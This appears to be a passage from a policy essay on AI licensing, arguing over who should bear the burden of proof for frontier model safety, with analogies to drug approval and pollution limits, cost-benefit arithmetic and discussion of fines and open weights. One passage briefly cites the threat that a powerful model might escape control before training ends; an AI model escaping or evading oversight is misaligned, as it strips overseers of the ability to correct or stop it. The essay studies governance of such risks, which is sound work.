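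Luca Righetti, by contrast, expects that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous before they can stop it, so he wants tests that would convince sceptics, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon. He points out that a model that can't answer biology questions is probably safe in that respect, while one that can is not necessarily dangerous. The inference to safety holds only if the testers drew out everything the model could do. The tests he wants would be expensive, as the inconclusive trial with 153 novices showed.

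Some proposals that sound like licensing leave the burden of persuasion on the authority. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty under which government safety institutes audit large models and may pause development "if risks are unacceptable". If the institutes must show that the risks are unacceptable, development continues when the evidence is unclear. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 to bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. This would give developers a burden of production, but not the burden of persuasion they would bear if a licence depended on the test results.

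In September 2026 OpenAI took the position that a safety case should come before a frontier training run, which trains a model at the limit of current capabilities. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that thieves could steal a model that a company uses only internally, and that a sufficiently powerful model might escape control before training ends. A rule that applied only at release would miss both dangers. She proposes safety cases at each stage of a government-run project, reviewed by a board with legal power to refuse.

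The drawback is that nobody can test a model before it exists. A safety case made before training would have to rely on forecasts from smaller models, and new abilities sometimes surprise even the developers. Such a case could more easily establish that the company will keep the model secure and watch it closely. The company would need a second case to show that the finished model is safe to release.

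### Whether anyone can make the case

The most serious objection to a permission regime is that no agreed test can prove an advanced model safe. The UK's AI Security Institute has written that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function", and small changes to the wording of a question can greatly change a model's score. If a regulator demanded near-certainty that a model was safe, a licensing rule could in effect ban advanced models.

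Supporters can answer that the difficulty of proving safety is a poor reason to presume it. A safety case can also use more than capability tests. A developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or that security and filters would keep people from using that ability. The institute and outside researchers have published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack abilities. Still, these methods are new, and a regulator can't fix the problem by accepting weaker proof. A one-in-five chance of mass deaths is intolerable, even if 80 per cent confidence may be enough when testing the growth of water fleas.

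Licensing rules can demand more or less of a developer, depending on the standard of proof and the maximum risk they set. Given that trial's results, a developer that had to rule out a doubling of novices' success would get permission under a preponderance standard but not under a 95% one.

Another objection is that a strict rule would block many harmless models. Suppose that 2 of every 100 new models are dangerous and that reviewers reject 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the others. They would block about 29 harmless models to stop about 2 dangerous ones. The rule would be worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model were at least about 16 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That seems easy to accept for a model that could help someone make a pandemic weapon, but it is much harder to accept for one whose worst likely failure is bad legal advice. The objection therefore supports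 requiring licences only for models that pose a few extreme dangers. A developer can also strengthen its safeguards and apply again, so some of the harm from a wrong refusal is only delay.

Licensing could also entrench the largest companies. A safety case that cost $10 million would use 2% of annual revenue at a company earning $500 million, but 0.05% at one earning $20 billion. Illinois exempts companies below a revenue threshold from its audits. Such a threshold works for paperwork but poorly for catastrophic risk, because a well-funded start-up can train a dangerous model before it has any revenue. Public funding for the tests would be better, although taxpayers would then pay for evidence that the developer should have an incentive to produce.

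The last common objection is that regulators lack the expertise to judge these arguments, but they would need even more expertise under a prohibition regime, because they would have to build the case for danger themselves. Under a permission regime, they can look for gaps in the developer's case and ask the developer to fill them. A weak regulator may still accept a polished but bad argument, and a government licence may then reassure people who would otherwise have been careful. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have already tested leading models, and the EU can appoint outside experts after checking their financial ties to the provider. Some researchers would leave routine tests to private auditors and give the most sensitive ones to public bodies with security clearance.

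### More like a discharge or more like a drug

A capability threshold can work like a pollution limit. The law sets the limit, the company measures and reports, and the authority acts when it can prove a breach. This suits harms that people can see and a developer can fix. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is an example from outside the rules on systemic risk. It bans, among other things, AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. An inspector can show that the outcome is reproducible by repeating it, and the provider can then add a filter.

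An AI model's ability to help make a pandemic virus is much harder to police this way, because a regulator cannot wait for the first violation and no tester can safely try the whole process. As with a new drug, somebody has to run indirect experiments beforehand and judge whether they are good enough evidence.

The developer also holds the evidence, but as Thayer argued, that alone supports only a burden of production. The EU's power to demand model weights does much of what that burden would do. But much of the important evidence does not exist until the developer pays for a study, which strengthens the case for putting the burden of persuasion on the developer, as it does for drugs.

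Whether the harm can be undone depends partly on how the company releases the model. If people use it through the company's own servers, the company can add safeguards or shut off access after an authority orders a recall. If it publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies. Wrongly allowing publication is therefore a permanent error, while wrongly refusing it can be corrected later. This makes the argument for requiring permission much stronger for published weights than for a hosted model, unless the hosted model could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed, or thieves could copy it.

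Fines deter poorly when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a provider with $20 billion in turnover releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the largest EU fine under the 3% rule would be $600 million, even if the provider were certain to pay it. Illinois and New York cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines of this size may get a company to publish a report on time, but they are too small to make it account for the full cost of a catastrophe, and a court could not collect the damages afterwards from a bankrupt company.

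On this evidence, AI law should treat thresholds for irreversible mass harm like those in drug approval, and thresholds for visible, correctable harm like pollution limits. Kaplow's model for future conduct supports the same division, since it justifies refusing permission at a low probability of harm when the harm would far exceed the benefit.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect, because a pill stays the same after approval while a model can gain abilities from new tools, better prompts or further training. Developers would therefore still need monitoring after a model was approved for release. Industrial plants already face both kinds of rule, since they need a permit before they discharge anything and must then keep to its limits. The EU has most of the monitoring in place, and providers may have to notify the Commission of a large model before they finish training it. But they do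 not have to wait for the Commission to examine the model before they release it, unless the Commission finds a prima facie breach and orders them to wait.
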